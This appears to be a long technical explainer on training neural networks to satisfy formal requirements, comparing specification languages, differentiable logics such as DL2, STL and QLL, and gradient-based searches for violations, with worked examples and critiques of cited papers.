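| "For all" and "there exists" nested in alternation | No | No |

In property-driven-ml, constant bounds keep the search simple because, after each step, the software only has to move any out-of-range input back to the nearest limit. If the precondition depended on the network's output, the search region would change with every weight update. If the bound on one input depends on another input, the region has a slanted boundary, a difficulty that arose in the drone study.

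An engineer can often work around these limits by using IMPLIES to move a condition that the precondition cannot express into the postcondition. For example, "if the readings are near the centre and the network's output is large, then Q" means the same as "if the readings are near the centre, then a large output implies Q". However, the search then covers a larger box, including points where the requirement imposes no constraint. In their paper, Flinkow and colleagues translate "or" in a precondition into the union of two regions, but their software stores one lower and one upper bound per input, which can describe only a single box. Writing two separate requirements, one for each box, would have the same effect as the "or".

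Because the postcondition is ordinary Python, it can contain almost any function that PyTorch can differentiate. The Lipschitz requirement, for example, uses Euclidean distance, which involves squares, so Marabou doesn't accept it. An engineer could train on this requirement but not check the result with Marabou. Vehicle has a similar mismatch within a single specification. With some logics, its training side can turn any well-typed specification into a loss, but its verification side reports an error wherever Marabou would fail. Daggitt and colleagues state in *Vehicle* that the language doesn't extend what Marabou can verify and only makes such properties easier to read and write.

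A harder limit is that VNN-LIB cannot express alternating quantifiers, as in the requirement that for every image there is some distance within which the label does not change. A verifier only checks whether some input satisfies a list of conditions. That is enough for a plain "for all", because the verifier can look for a single violation. But a violation of this requirement would be an image for which every distance fails, so the search for one would have to contain a "for all". In practice the engineer fixes the distance, epsilon, in advance, and the requirement becomes an ordinary "for all" with epsilon as a parameter.

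Vehicle's compiler must also be able to undo the scaling. For the car, this only requires solving a linear equation. If a network received the square of a distance, the compiler would also have to solve quadratic equations. The algorithm of Daggitt and colleagues lets users plug in a stronger equation solver for such cases. It can also pass non-linear constraints to a verifier, but few verifiers accept them.

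Vehicle can still express a wide range of properties. A property can apply a network twice, for example to require that a higher income never lowers a credit score, or compare a small network with the larger one it imitates. The Python class also receives two points, but one is always an example from the data, so the class cannot compare two arbitrary inputs.

### A proposed common language

Vehicle and property-driven-ml both serve people who want to verify or constrain a network over a region. A larger community works on neurosymbolic AI, which combines networks with logical reasoning. It has many systems, each with its own language. In *ULLER* (2024), short for "Unified Language for Learning and Reasoning", Emile van Krieken and colleagues proposed a common language for these systems.

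ULLER uses the syntax of first-order logic, except that a formula can also run a network, name the result and use it later in the formula. In the standard example, the data contain pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. For every pair, the formula classifies the two images, names the results n₁ and n₂, and states that n₁ + n₂ equals the recorded sum. The user can interpret the same formula classically, with fuzzy truth values or with probabilities. Suppose the network gives the first image a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being an 8, gives the second an 80% chance of being a 4 and a 20% chance of being a 9, and the recorded sum is 7. The classical interpretation takes the most likely digits, 3 and 4, and returns "true". The probabilistic interpretation returns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which training can try to increase.

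ULLER now has a partial implementation, although Flinkow and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it had none. *mULLER* (Schellhorn and Mossakowski, 2025) announced first versions in Python and Haskell, based on a reworked definition in which the different readings share one set of rules. *NeSyCat* (Schellhorn and Mossakowski, 2026) describes the software, which parses formulas, evaluates them under a chosen reading and lets users define new readings. It is untyped, so it has nothing like Vehicle's check on tensor sizes, and it cannot yet include neural networks, which are the reason for having the language. The original ULLER team's code was still unavailable in April 2026.

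Even a finished version would not replace Vehicle's language. In the digit example, "for all" ranges over the records in a data set, whereas the car requirement covers every pair of readings in a continuous range. Schellhorn and Mossakowski extend the definition to continuous ranges and show that it can state robustness for images. However, for a "for all" over such a range, the faster of their two implementations checks the statement at 1,000 random points. Random points can miss violations that an attack would find. In the MNIST experiment of Flinkow and colleagues, which drew one random point per digit, this happened around most digits.

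## How does a logical formula become a loss?

Whether an engineer writes a requirement in Vehicle or as a Python class, training needs a number that gradient descent can reduce. A differentiable logic computes this number by first turning each comparison in the formula into a number that depends on the network's output, then replacing each "and", "or", "not" or "implies" with an arithmetic operation on the numbers of its parts. A separate search usually handles the "for all" over inputs. It picks an input from the region, and the logic scores the formula at that input.

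The requirement not to confuse clothing with footwear is a convenient example. Suppose that at some input near a picture of a shirt, the network gives "shirt" a score of 1, "sneaker" 3 and "ankle boot" 1.5. Leaving out sandals, the formula is

sneaker ≤ shirt and ankle boot ≤ shirt

The network violates the first comparison by 2 and the second by 0.5. The logics differ mainly in how they combine these two numbers.

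### Logics designed for training

Researchers designed three of the logics, DL2, STL and quantitative linear logic (QLL), for learning. STL is named after signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on signals that change over time, and the version here comes from a 2020 paper by Varnai and Dimarogonas. In the table, s and t are numbers such as scores, and a and b are the values of the formulas A and B. Varnai and Dimarogonas count high values as true, but the table reverses the signs of those values so that lower is better in every column.

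| | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values that count as true | 0 | 0 or less | 0 or less |
| s ≤ t | max(s − t, 0) | s − t | s − t |
| A and B | a + b | a weighted average, described below | ln(exp(pa) + exp(pb)) / p |
| A or B | a × b | minus the "and" of −a and −b | −ln(exp(−pa) + exp(−pb)) / p |
| not A | rewrite the formula | −a | −a |
| A implies B | rewrite as "not A, or B" | b − a | b − a |

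DL2 uses a sum for "and" because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if all of them are. It uses a product for "or" because a product is 0 if any factor is. The table of logics in the 2025 paper by Flinkow and colleagues swaps the two. This must be a mistake, since with a product for "and" the loss would drop to 0 once the network stopped confusing the shirt with a sneaker, even if it still badly confused the shirt with a boot. The team's 2026 paper uses the sum for "and", as does *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). Similarly, one equation in the paper by Capucci and colleagues swaps the symbols for QLL's "and" and "or".

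DL2 has no operation for "not", because its loss is 0 whenever a formula holds, by whatever margin. The software instead moves "not" inwards, so that "not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)", until it reaches a comparison that it can negate. The negation of s ≤ t is t < s, which DL2 treats as "t ≤ s and t ≠ s". The penalty for t = s is a constant, so it adds nothing to the gradient.

STL and QLL give each comparison a signed value. A comparison that holds by a margin of 2 has the value −2, and "not" changes the sign. However, these logics cannot distinguish < from ≤. When s = t, both "s ≤ t" and its negation have the value 0 and count as true.

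QLL's "and" is log-sum-exp, a function that machine learning already uses as a smooth substitute for the maximum. The user sets the hardness, p, and as p grows, "and" approaches the maximum and "or" the minimum. Flinkow and colleagues chose these operations on a principle they call naturality. Cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss for classifiers, is an additive quantity, so they want the logical loss to be the same kind of quantity.

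A problem with DL2's use of a product for "or" is that the relative weight of "or" and "and" in training depends on the units. Two violations of 0.1 metres give an "or" of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but in centimetres the same violations give 10 × 10 = 100. The change of units multiplies every two-part "or" by 10,000 and every "and" by 100. Changing the units also affects QLL, where it has the same effect as changing p.

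STL avoids this problem by using ratios. Let m be the highest value among the parts, and let r = (v − m)/m for a part with value v. If m is positive (at least one part is violated), the "and" is the average of m × exp(r) over the parts, weighted by exp(νr). If m is negative, it is the average of v, weighted by exp(−νr). The user sets ν, which has the same role as p. The formula divides by m, so it needs special treatment when m is 0, and Flinkow and colleagues could not use it on a requirement that compares the correct label's score with itself.

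### Which violations training works on

For training, the gradient of the loss matters more than its value. Each pair in the last column below gives the loss's rate of change with respect to the first violation (2) and the second (0.5).

| Version of "and" | Value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 2.5 | (1, 1) |
| Plain maximum | 2 | (1, 0) |
| QLL, p = 2 | 2.02 | (0.95, 0.05) |
| STL, ν = 2 | 1.81 | (0.92, −0.07) |

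DL2 gives the ankle boot comparison as much weight as the sneaker comparison, although the network violates it far less. The plain maximum gives the ankle boot no weight until the sneaker's score has fallen to the same level. QLL gives most of the weight to the larger violation and some to the smaller one. In general, the first part's share under QLL is exp(pa) / (exp(pa) + exp(pb)), which is never exactly 0 for finite values.

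For "or", training should concentrate on the part easiest to satisfy. QLL does this, with a gradient of (0.05, 0.95). DL2 multiplies the losses of the two parts, so the gradient for each part is the other part's loss, which gives (0.5, 2).

Varnai and Dimarogonas introduced the term shadow-lifting for the property that the plain maximum lacks here. Informally, improving any one part of an "and" must improve the whole. The exact definition varies. Affeldt and colleagues require a positive rate of change with respect to each part at points where all the parts have the same non-zero value. Flinkow and colleagues require the connective to be strictly increasing in every part, whether or not the parts have equal values.

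STL's "and" meets the weaker definition but not the stronger one. In the example, its rate for the ankle boot is negative, so reducing that violation slightly raises the total loss. Removing the violation entirely would raise the loss from 1.81 to 1.85. Flinkow and colleagues list STL as shadow-lifting, although it fails their own definition in this example. They observe that STL's gradients point in noticeably different directions from those of the maximum, and suggest this as a reason STL trained less well than QLL.

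### Fuzzy logics

Fuzzy logics give every statement a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Training has to raise this degree, so the loss can be, for example, 1 minus the degree. In the next table, a and b are degrees of truth. The last column gives the degree of the implication from a to b when a is greater than b, and otherwise that degree is 1.

| Logic | A and B | A or B | not A | A implies B |
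|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 | b |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1 − a | 1 − a + b |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 | b/a |
| Yager | max(1 − ((1 − a)^r + (1 − b)^r)^(1/r), 0) | min((a^r + b^r)^(1/r), 1) | 1 − (1 − (1 − a)^r)^(1/r) | 1 − ((1 − b)^r − (1 − a)^r)^(1/r) |

Yager's logic, which has a parameter r, coincides with Łukasiewicz's at r = 1 and approaches Gödel's as r grows. All four logics also have a second "and" and a second "or", which are the minimum and maximum. The table lists the versions that Flinkow and colleagues used for training.

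A comparison between scores has no obvious degree of truth, so somebody has to choose one. For positive numbers, Affeldt and colleagues define the degree of s ≤ t as 1 − max((s − t)/(s + t), 0). This gives the sneaker comparison a degree of 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 and the ankle boot comparison 0.8. With this definition, the network could come close to satisfying the formula without changing any of its predictions. For example, adding 100 to every score would raise the sneaker comparison's degree from 0.5 to 0.99.

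With degrees of 0.5 and 0.8, the "and" is 0.5 in Gödel logic, 0.3 in Łukasiewicz logic, 0.4 in product logic and 0.46 in Yager logic with r = 2. Gödel's gradient is (1, 0), so training ignores the second part, which is the same shadow problem as with the plain maximum. The other three have nonzero gradients for both parts here, but they have difficulties elsewhere. If the degrees fall to 0.3 and 0.6, Łukasiewicz's "and" is 0 and stays 0 under small changes, so the gradient is zero even though the violation is serious. Yager's "and" is also flat when both degrees are low enough.

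Product logic has a milder form of this problem. An "and" of ten parts, each with degree 0.1, has a gradient of 0.000000001 with respect to each part. Its "not", like Gödel's, jumps between 0 and 1 and is flat everywhere else, which makes it useless for gradient descent. Flinkow and colleagues' 2025 software replaces Gödel's "not" with 1 − a.

With DL2 and the fuzzy logics, the loss is also constant wherever a requirement already holds, which makes it harder to search for nearby violations. STL and QLL avoid this problem because a comparison's loss keeps falling as its margin grows, but this also rewards the network for widening a margin that may already be wide enough.

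### An impossible combination

Two more properties seem reasonable to require of an "and". It should be idempotent, meaning that "A and A" has the same value as A. Otherwise, stating a requirement twice changes its weight, and in DL2 the weight doubles. It should also be associative, meaning that "(A and B) and C" has the same value as "A and (B and C)".

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no connective on the real numbers can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once. The proof is short with the stronger definition of shadow-lifting. Let a, b and c be the values of A, B and "A and B". By associativity, "A and (A and B)" has the same value as "(A and A) and B", which by idempotence is c. So combining a with c gives c, and by idempotence so does combining c with c. Because the connective is strictly increasing, a must equal c. The same argument from the other side gives b = c,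 so the connective could only combine parts whose values were already equal.

Every logic has to do without at least one of the three properties:

| Logic | Idempotent "and" | Associative "and" | Shadow-lifting "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Łukasiewicz | No | Yes | No |
| Yager | No | Yes | No |
| Product | No | Yes | Yes |
| DL2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| STL | Yes | No | In the weaker sense only |
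| QLL | No | Yes | Yes |

The effect of a missing property depends on the logic. STL's "and" is not associative, so if it joined only two parts at a time, the loss would depend on how they were grouped. Suppose the network also violates the sandal comparison by 0.5. With ν = 2, combining the two smaller violations first gives 1.81, while combining the sneaker and the ankle boot first gives 1.63. STL avoids this ambiguity by defining a single "and" for a whole list. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues point out in *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) that this changes the specification language, which makes STL harder to compare with other logics.

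Conjunction in QLL is not idempotent, because "A and A" exceeds A by (ln 2)/p, whatever the value of A. The difference shrinks as p grows, and Flinkow and colleagues consider it an acceptable trade-off for keeping associativity.

### Why a soft loss is not a certificate

The same constant can give a QLL loss the wrong sign. With p = 2, (ln 2)/p is about 0.35. If two comparisons both hold with a margin of 0.1, each has the value −0.1, but their "and" is about +0.25, which indicates a violation even though the formula holds. "Or" errs in the opposite direction. If two comparisons are both violated by 0.1, their "or" is about −0.25, which indicates that the formula holds even though neither comparison does.

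The error in QLL's "or" is more serious than the error in its "and". QLL's "and" is never lower than the plain maximum, so if a formula joins comparisons only with "and", a loss of 0 or less shows that the formula holds at that input. Its "or" is never higher than the plain minimum, so if a formula contains "or", a loss of 0 or less does not guarantee that it holds.

The second ACAS Xu property is an example of this. It amounts to an "or", because at least one of the other four scores must be as high as the score for "clear of conflict". If the "clear of conflict" score is 0.5 higher than each of the other four, the network violates the property, but with p = 2 the loss is 0.5 − (ln 4)/2, or about −0.19.

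The opposite error occurs with the requirement that the correct label has the highest score. Flinkow and colleagues write this requirement as an "and" over all labels, including the correct one, and comparing the correct label with itself always gives 0. The "and" is therefore always above 0, however confident and correct the network is. At p = 1 the "and" equals the cross-entropy at that input, so minimising it at inputs found by a search is ordinary adversarial training.

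Raising p reduces the error but brings back the shadow. At p = 10, the constant for two parts is only 0.07, but the ankle boot's share of the gradient in the shirt example falls from 0.05 to about 0.0000003. Flinkow and colleagues prove that a QLL formula holds exactly when its value is 0 or less, but only for p = ∞, where the connectives are the plain maximum and minimum. It is therefore sensible to train with a finite p and check the formula with p = ∞. STL avoids this problem because its "and" is positive whenever a part is violated and negative whenever all parts hold with some margin.

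Even at p = ∞, QLL's "implies" differs from ordinary implication. It counts as true only when the conclusion is at least as true as the premise. If the premise has the value −1 and the conclusion −0.5, both are true, but the implication has the value +0.5 and counts as false. An engineer who wants the usual meaning of "A implies B" has to write "not A, or B". The theorem is still correct, because its definition of truth for "implies" is the same as QLL's.

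Flinkow and colleagues use the definition to express comparisons and to select the correct label, and it suits both purposes. Their formula has a clause for every possible label, stating that if this label is correct, the network must meet a certain condition. For a wrong label, the premise has the value +∞ and the implication −∞, so the clause drops out of the sum inside the logarithm.

### Satisfying a rule by avoiding its premise

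A network can satisfy "A implies B" by making B true or by making A false. If A is about the input, such as "both readings are near the centre", the network can't make it false. If A is about the network's output, training may make A false because that is easier, even though the engineer wanted B. The workaround in property-driven-ml that moves a condition on the output into the postcondition makes this possible.

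Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, call this shortcut satisfaction. To demonstrate it, they removed the label from every handwritten 6 in the MNIST training data and instead gave the network the rule that an image is a 6 if it is a 9 when turned upside down. A network that learned from the rule as intended would recognise sixes without having seen one labelled.

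With DL2, the network satisfied the rule on 91.3% of the sixes but classified none of them as a 6. It had learned not to classify upside-down sixes as nines. Its overall accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the rule. With semantic loss, an older method for propositional formulas, the network satisfied the rule on 97.0% of the sixes but again classified none of them as a 6.

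DL2's formula helps to explain the result. It rewrites the rule as "the upside-down image is not a 9, or the image is a 6" and multiplies the two violations, so the gradient for each violation equals the other violation. A network trained without labelled 6s gives that label almost no probability, so the violation of "the image is a 6" starts near its maximum. This creates a strong gradient towards making the premise, "the upside-down image is a 9", false. As the premise becomes false, the gradient towards recognising 6s shrinks, and it vanishes once the product reaches 0.

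Li and colleagues propose giving each part of an "and" or "or" an adjustable weight, which they call a dual variable. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the loss is the weighted sum of the violations. Training moves the weights towards the parts with the largest violations for "and", and towards those with the smallest for "or". If the weights settle, the loss equals the maximum or minimum violation, respectively. Until then, every part with some weight still gets a gradient, even when another part of the "or" is already satisfied.

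With this method, the network satisfied the rule on 98.9% of the sixes and classified 97.7% of them as sixes. Overall accuracy rose to 98.8%. The network also recognised 75.2% of the sixes in USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits, where every other method the team tried recognised none. These results are strong evidence that the method works, but only for one rule. The formula does not prevent the weights from settling on values that make the premise false, so an engineer should still measure how often the conclusion holds as well as how often the rule does, as Li and colleagues did.

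With the fuzzy logics and QLL, a network can also reduce the loss by making the premise less true. A fuzzy implication reaches degree 1 as soon as the premise is no truer than the conclusion. QLL's b − a falls by the same amount whether the conclusion improves by 1 or the premise worsens by 1, and it has no lower limit. This does no harm in the experiments of Flinkow and colleagues because the premises concern the data labels, which the network cannot change.

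### What researchers have proved

DL2's loss is provably 0 exactly when the formula holds, which rules out some poor translations. Łukasiewicz logic, for example, fails a comparable test, because the "or" of two statements with degree 0.5 has degree 1 although neither is fully true. But DL2's guarantee does not imply that a lower loss brings the network closer to satisfying the formula.

In DL2, a weaker formula can have a higher loss than a stronger one. If the network violates A by 2 and B by 3, the loss is 2 for A alone but 6 for "A or B", even though "A or B" is easier to satisfy. Li and colleagues prove that their translation avoids this once the weights have settled. If one formula implies another, its loss is at least as high in every situation, and the converse also holds. However, the guarantee holds only at that point, where their loss is the plain maximum and minimum and the shadow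 problem returns.

Comparing the logics was difficult at first because each had its own language. DL2 handled "for all" outside the logic, STL had its own kind of "and", and the fuzzy logics had no way to refer to vectors or networks. Ślusarz and colleagues therefore designed a common language, the Logic of Differentiable Logics (LDL), with types, vectors, networks, "for all" and "there exists". A user writes a specification once in LDL, and chooses a logic by supplying its range of values and its connectives. The parts of LDL that don't depend on this choice, such as looking up an entry of a vector, are defined only once. LDL also makes the probability distribution of the data part of a formula's meaning, whereas earlier logics had treated the distribution informally.

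Affeldt and colleagues then formalised a smaller version of this language, covering DL2, STL and the four fuzzy logics, in the theorem prover Rocq. They report finding and fixing errors in the published literature. They also supplied missing parts of the shadow-lifting proofs, which required L'Hôpital's rule, a standard result about limits, and added their proof of the rule to a public library. For STL, they proved that as ν tends to infinity, the "and" becomes the plain minimum of the original truth values, so it gains associativity but loses shadow-lifting.

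Affeldt and colleagues left out LDL's quantifiers to keep the language manageable, so their results cover only the connectives and comparisons. The results also do not establish that any particular training software implements these correctly. Janis Bailitis and colleagues have also begun to formalise QLL in Rocq.

Capucci and colleagues give the intermediate values of the loss a meaning by changing what counts as a proof. In ordinary logic, a proof is either valid or not. In QLL, a proof has a degree of validity, which is a number from 0 upwards. The basic statements get their numbers from the data labels and the network's outputs, and each rule of proof combines the numbers of its premises by a fixed operation. The provability of a formula is the highest validity that its proofs can reach, or approach. The adequacy theorem states that, for a given network and input,

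provability = exp(−loss)

A loss of 0 corresponds to a provability of 1, and the loss of 2.02 in the shirt example corresponds to a provability of 0.13. Reducing the loss always increases the formula's provability, which justifies training better than a theorem that covers only a loss of 0.

How much this helps an engineer depends on whether they care about provability in QLL. The theorem holds for every p, but provability is soft at a finite p. In the earlier example of two comparisons that both hold with a margin of 0.1, the provability is 0.78, although the formula is true in the ordinary sense. Capucci and colleagues also derive a yes-or-no version, which counts any provability above 0 as "yes". Any formula with a finite loss passes that test, even if it is badly violated.

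The restriction to propositional formulas matters more, because QLL cannot yet express "for every image in this epsilon-cube", which would need an "and" with infinitely many parts. It can express "for every label" because the number of labels is fixed. The theorem therefore applies to one input at a time and relies on a search outside the logic to find the input with the highest loss. Capucci and colleagues hope to add soft quantifiers that use integrals over a region, which would let the logic itself express "for all" over that region.

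## How does a tool enforce a requirement on inputs that are not in the data?

A specification covers a whole region of inputs, but a differentiable logic scores one input at a time. Training software therefore searches the region for the input with the highest logical loss it can find and trains on that input. It repeats the search at every training step, because changing the network to remove one violation can create another elsewhere.

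### The training objective

Let θ be the network's weights, L the prediction loss, ℓ the logical loss for the postcondition Q, and R the region that the precondition P describes. In their 2025 framework, Flinkow and colleagues choose θ to minimise the average, over all examples (x, y) in the data, of

λ · L(f(x), y) + (1 − λ) · max over x′ in R of ℓ(x′)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the data count relative to the requirement. Ordinary adversarial training also minimises over weights and maximises over inputs, but it maximises the prediction loss itself, so the only requirement it can enforce is that the network still predicts y near x.

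One training step on a batch of examples has four parts:

1. The software looks up the region R for each example.
2. With the weights fixed, it searches R for the point x′ with the highest logical loss.
3. It calculates the prediction loss at x and the logical loss at x′.
4. It combines the two losses and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the total.

The point x′ needs no label, because Q applies directly to the network's output. It is useful only for the current weights, so the software discards it after the step.

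The search may miss the true maximum, so the value that training minimises can be too low. Certified training avoids this by replacing the search with a provable upper bound.

### From precondition to region

Flinkow and colleagues build R from the parts of P. A condition on one input, such as "the speed is between 0 and 60", gives a hyper-rectangle (a box) with those bounds for the speed and the full permitted range for every other input. "And" becomes the intersection of two regions, "or" becomes their union, and "not" becomes the complement of a region.

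The intersection of two boxes is always another box (or empty). To find it, the software takes the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds for each input. A union usually isn't a box. For example, the sixth ACAS Xu property in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is at least 12,000 feet away, at an angle either between 0.7 and π radians or between −π and −0.7. The smallest single box that contains both ranges also includes the angles between −0.7 and 0.7, where the intruder is ahead, and these make up 22% of the box. The precondition also limits the intruder's heading to almost exactly the opposite of the aircraft's own. A network trained on the single box would therefore learn to advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is ahead and flying towards it. At the top speeds in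 the property, the two aircraft would cover the 12,000 feet between them in five seconds.

"Not" causes the same problem, since the complement of "between 100 and 200" is two separate ranges.

Because property-driven-ml stores only one box per example, the engineer has to handle "or" by hand. One option is to search each box separately and train on the higher of the two losses, which gives the maximum over both boxes but doubles the computation for the search. Another is to attach one box to half of the examples and the other box to the rest. The sixth property has a simpler solution, since its "or" arises only because the angle jumps from π to −π directly behind the aircraft. If the network received angles from 0 to 2π instead, the two ranges would become one, from 0.7 to about 5.58.

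Slanted boundaries need a different workaround. The gliding drone should follow the path y = −x, and it counts as far above the path when y is at least 2 − x. Flinkow and colleagues replace x in this bound with the horizontal position of the data point, which makes the bound constant within each box. For a data point at x = 20, y must be at least −18. The box must also keep x close to 20, because otherwise it would include the position x = 5, y = −18, which is 13 metres below the path, and the network would learn to pitch down there. The definitions in the paper don't include this limit.

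A region can also be empty by mistake. The paper defines "moving fast" as a velocity of at most −0.3 along the drone's own x-axis, but gives that velocity's range as 0.97 to 3.49 metres per second. No input satisfies both, so the requirement that uses this condition would hold trivially. But the paper reports that the ordinarily trained network violated it at every sampled input, so the experiment must have used other bounds. The most likely explanation is a wrong subscript, since −0.3 is within the range of the velocity along the y-axis. A tool could catch such mistakes by checking that no lower bound exceeds its upper bound.

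### The second ACAS Xu property as a box

The precondition of the second property, about a distant and much slower intruder, gives this box:

| Input | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder (feet) | 55,947.691 | 60,760 |
| Angle to intruder (radians) | −3.141592 | 3.141592 |
| Intruder's heading (radians) | −3.141592 | 3.141592 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 1,145 | 1,200 |
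| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 0 | 60 |

The property sets only three of these ten numbers: the lower bounds on distance and own speed, and the upper bound on the intruder's speed. The other seven are the limits of the full input ranges, which Katz and colleagues list under the seventh property. Flinkow and colleagues misplaced the 60 among the lower bounds, so the box they printed overlaps this one only where the intruder's speed is exactly 60.

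The correct box covers 7.9% of the range of distances, 5% of the range of own speeds and 5% of the range of intruder speeds, or about 0.02% of the whole input space. If the training data were spread evenly over that space, only about one example in 5,000 would fall inside the box, so those examples would have little influence on ordinary training.

The software must rescale the bounds in the same way as the network's inputs. If it rescales each input separately, the rescaled bounds still form a box.

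It is less clear whether an engineer should train on this property. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. Training them to satisfy the property would reduce that tendency.

### Searching the box

Projected gradient descent starts at a random point in the box. At each step, it calculates the gradient of the logical loss with respect to the inputs. It then uses only the sign of the gradient to move each input by a fixed step size in the direction that raises the loss. If an input leaves its range, the software resets it to the nearest bound.

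In the example of the car in a crosswind, suppose that early in training the controller returns 0 for every input. The requirement is then that 2x − y must lie between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. The search starts at x = 1 and y = 0, with a step size of 0.8 metres (0.1 in the network's scaled inputs).

| Step | x (metres) | y (metres) | 2x − y | DL2 loss |
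|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 4.4 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 2.6 | −1.6 | 6.8 | 5.55 |
| 3 | 3.25 | −2.4 | 8.9 | 7.65 |
| 4 | 3.25 | −3.2 | 9.7 | 8.45 |
| 5 | 3.25 | −3.25 | 9.75 | 8.5 |

After five steps the search has reached the corner of the box with the worst violation. With a step size of 0.01, five steps would raise the loss only to 1.95.

Steps can also be too long. *A Framework for Property-driven Machine Learning in PyTorch* (Flinkow, 2025) illustrates the library with a step size of 0.01 and an epsilon of 0.001, so one step is longer than the cube is wide. Each step moves every input with a non-zero gradient to one of its bounds, skipping the values in between. The example on PyPI's *Property-Driven Machine Learning* page also uses a step size of 0.01, with 20 steps. On the car's box, those steps could cross at most a quarter of each input's range.

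Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) report in *WITCHcraft* that this kind of attack is highly sensitive to the step size unless it restarts from several points. They draw the step size at random, which gave better results than standard PGD on two image collections without extra computation. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoPGD in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It adapts the step size to the progress of the search and the number of steps available. In their comparison, PGD with a fixed step size soon stopped improving, while AutoPGD continued to find higher losses. Flinkow and colleagues use a version of AutoPGD modified for boxes.

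Random restarts repeat the search from new starting points and keep the worst violation. The evidence on their value is mixed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports similar final losses across 100,000 restarts, which suggests that a few are enough. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes an image classifier whose accuracy under attack fell from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps without restarts, and to 52.9% when 1,000 restarts were added. The test with restarts used only 1,000 images, so part of the difference may be due to the choice of images. Both studies attacked the prediction loss, which usually has a gradient everywhere. Restarts matter more for a logical loss that is flat over part of the region.

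Vehicle calls its search procedure a sampler. According to Vehicle's *Training with a specification*, the default sampler takes 10 points and moves them in the direction of the gradient's sign for 5 steps, with a step size inferred from the bounds. To replace the default, the engineer writes a class with a `get_loss` method, which receives the lower and upper bounds, the function to search, and whether to minimise or maximise it. The method returns the losses at the points it found. The engineer then passes the method to the loader under the name of the variable after "forall", which for the car would be `samplers={"r": MySampler().get_loss}`. Because the method receives only one lower and one upper bound, a custom sampler also starts from a single box.

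### Why a weak search makes training look successful

If the search misses the violations, the logical loss is as low as if the network satisfied the requirement, so training doesn't correct them. An attack that uses the same search also misses them, so the network appears to pass the test.

Flat losses such as DL2's make this more likely, because a search that starts where the requirement already holds cannot move. With the car's untrained controller, the requirement holds on 19% of the box, so about one start in five is wasted. This does little harm at first, but the flat part grows as training progresses. Once violations remain in only 1% of a box, thirty random starts would find one 26% of the time, and two starts only 2% of the time.

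*Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees* (Flinkow and Monahan, 2026) proposes replacing DL2's max(s − t, 0) with softplus, ln(1 + exp(s − t)), whose gradient is never zero. Where a comparison holds by a margin of 2, the gradient is only 0.12, but this is enough for PGD because it uses only the gradient's sign.

In their 2026 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues measured how much the choice of search matters. They attacked each trained network twice, first with a search that used the logic from training and then with one that used QLL, whose loss does not go flat. The table gives the share of cases in which each attack found no violation. Its last column covers networks trained without any logic.

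| Requirement | Training logic | Attack with training logic | Attack with QLL | Ordinary training, attack with QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label scores highest (MNIST) | Gödel | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Correct label scores highest (MNIST) | DL2 | 70.4% | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| Clothing not confused with footwear | DL2 | 99.8% | 61.8% | 35.8% |
| No two opposite faces of a die | Gödel | 95.0% | 55.3% | 56.5% |

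DL2 improved the networks, but by much less than its own attack suggested. Gödel logic achieved almost nothing in either experiment. In the last row, the network receives a photograph of a die and must not report two opposite faces as visible at once. The verifier's results for this requirement, including the spread between repeated runs, are identical to the last printed digit for networks trained with Gödel logic, with Łukasiewicz logic and without any logic. The simplest explanation is that the logical loss never changed the weights. The search may have found no violations, or the logic may have provided no gradient at those it found. In either case, an ordinary network appeared 95% secure under the attack with Gödel logic.

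Vehicle's documentation gives DL2 as the default logic in one place and Vehicle's own logic in another, so users should check which one they are using.

### Balancing the two losses

Even with a perfect search, training can fail because the two losses are on different scales. For example, a model might have a single weight w and a prediction loss of w², which is lowest at w = 0. The requirement is that w is at least 1 metre, so the DL2 loss is 1 − w while w is below 1. Each loss is multiplied by a fixed 0.5, as in the examples in Vehicle's documentation.

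With the violation in metres, training settles at w = 0.5, where the two gradients cancel. In kilometres, the logical loss is 1,000 times smaller and training settles at w = 0.0005, so the requirement has almost no effect. In centimetres, the logical loss is 100 times larger than in metres. If each update moves w by 0.1 times the gradient, the first update takes w from 0 to 5. The prediction loss there is 25, although w = 1 would satisfy the requirement with a prediction loss of 1. After that, w drifts back until it falls below 1, then jumps up again.

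An engineer can correct for the units by trying many fixed weights, but each attempt requires a full training run. GradNorm, a 2018 method for networks that learn several tasks, instead adjusts the weights during training. It keeps the gradients of the losses at comparable sizes and gives more weight to a loss that is falling slowly. *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics* (Flinkow, 2024) reports that GradNorm gave better results than a search over fixed weights. But GradNorm does not control how much accuracy is given up for the requirement. Flinkow and colleagues used it in the MNIST experiment in which a fuzzy logic lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points.

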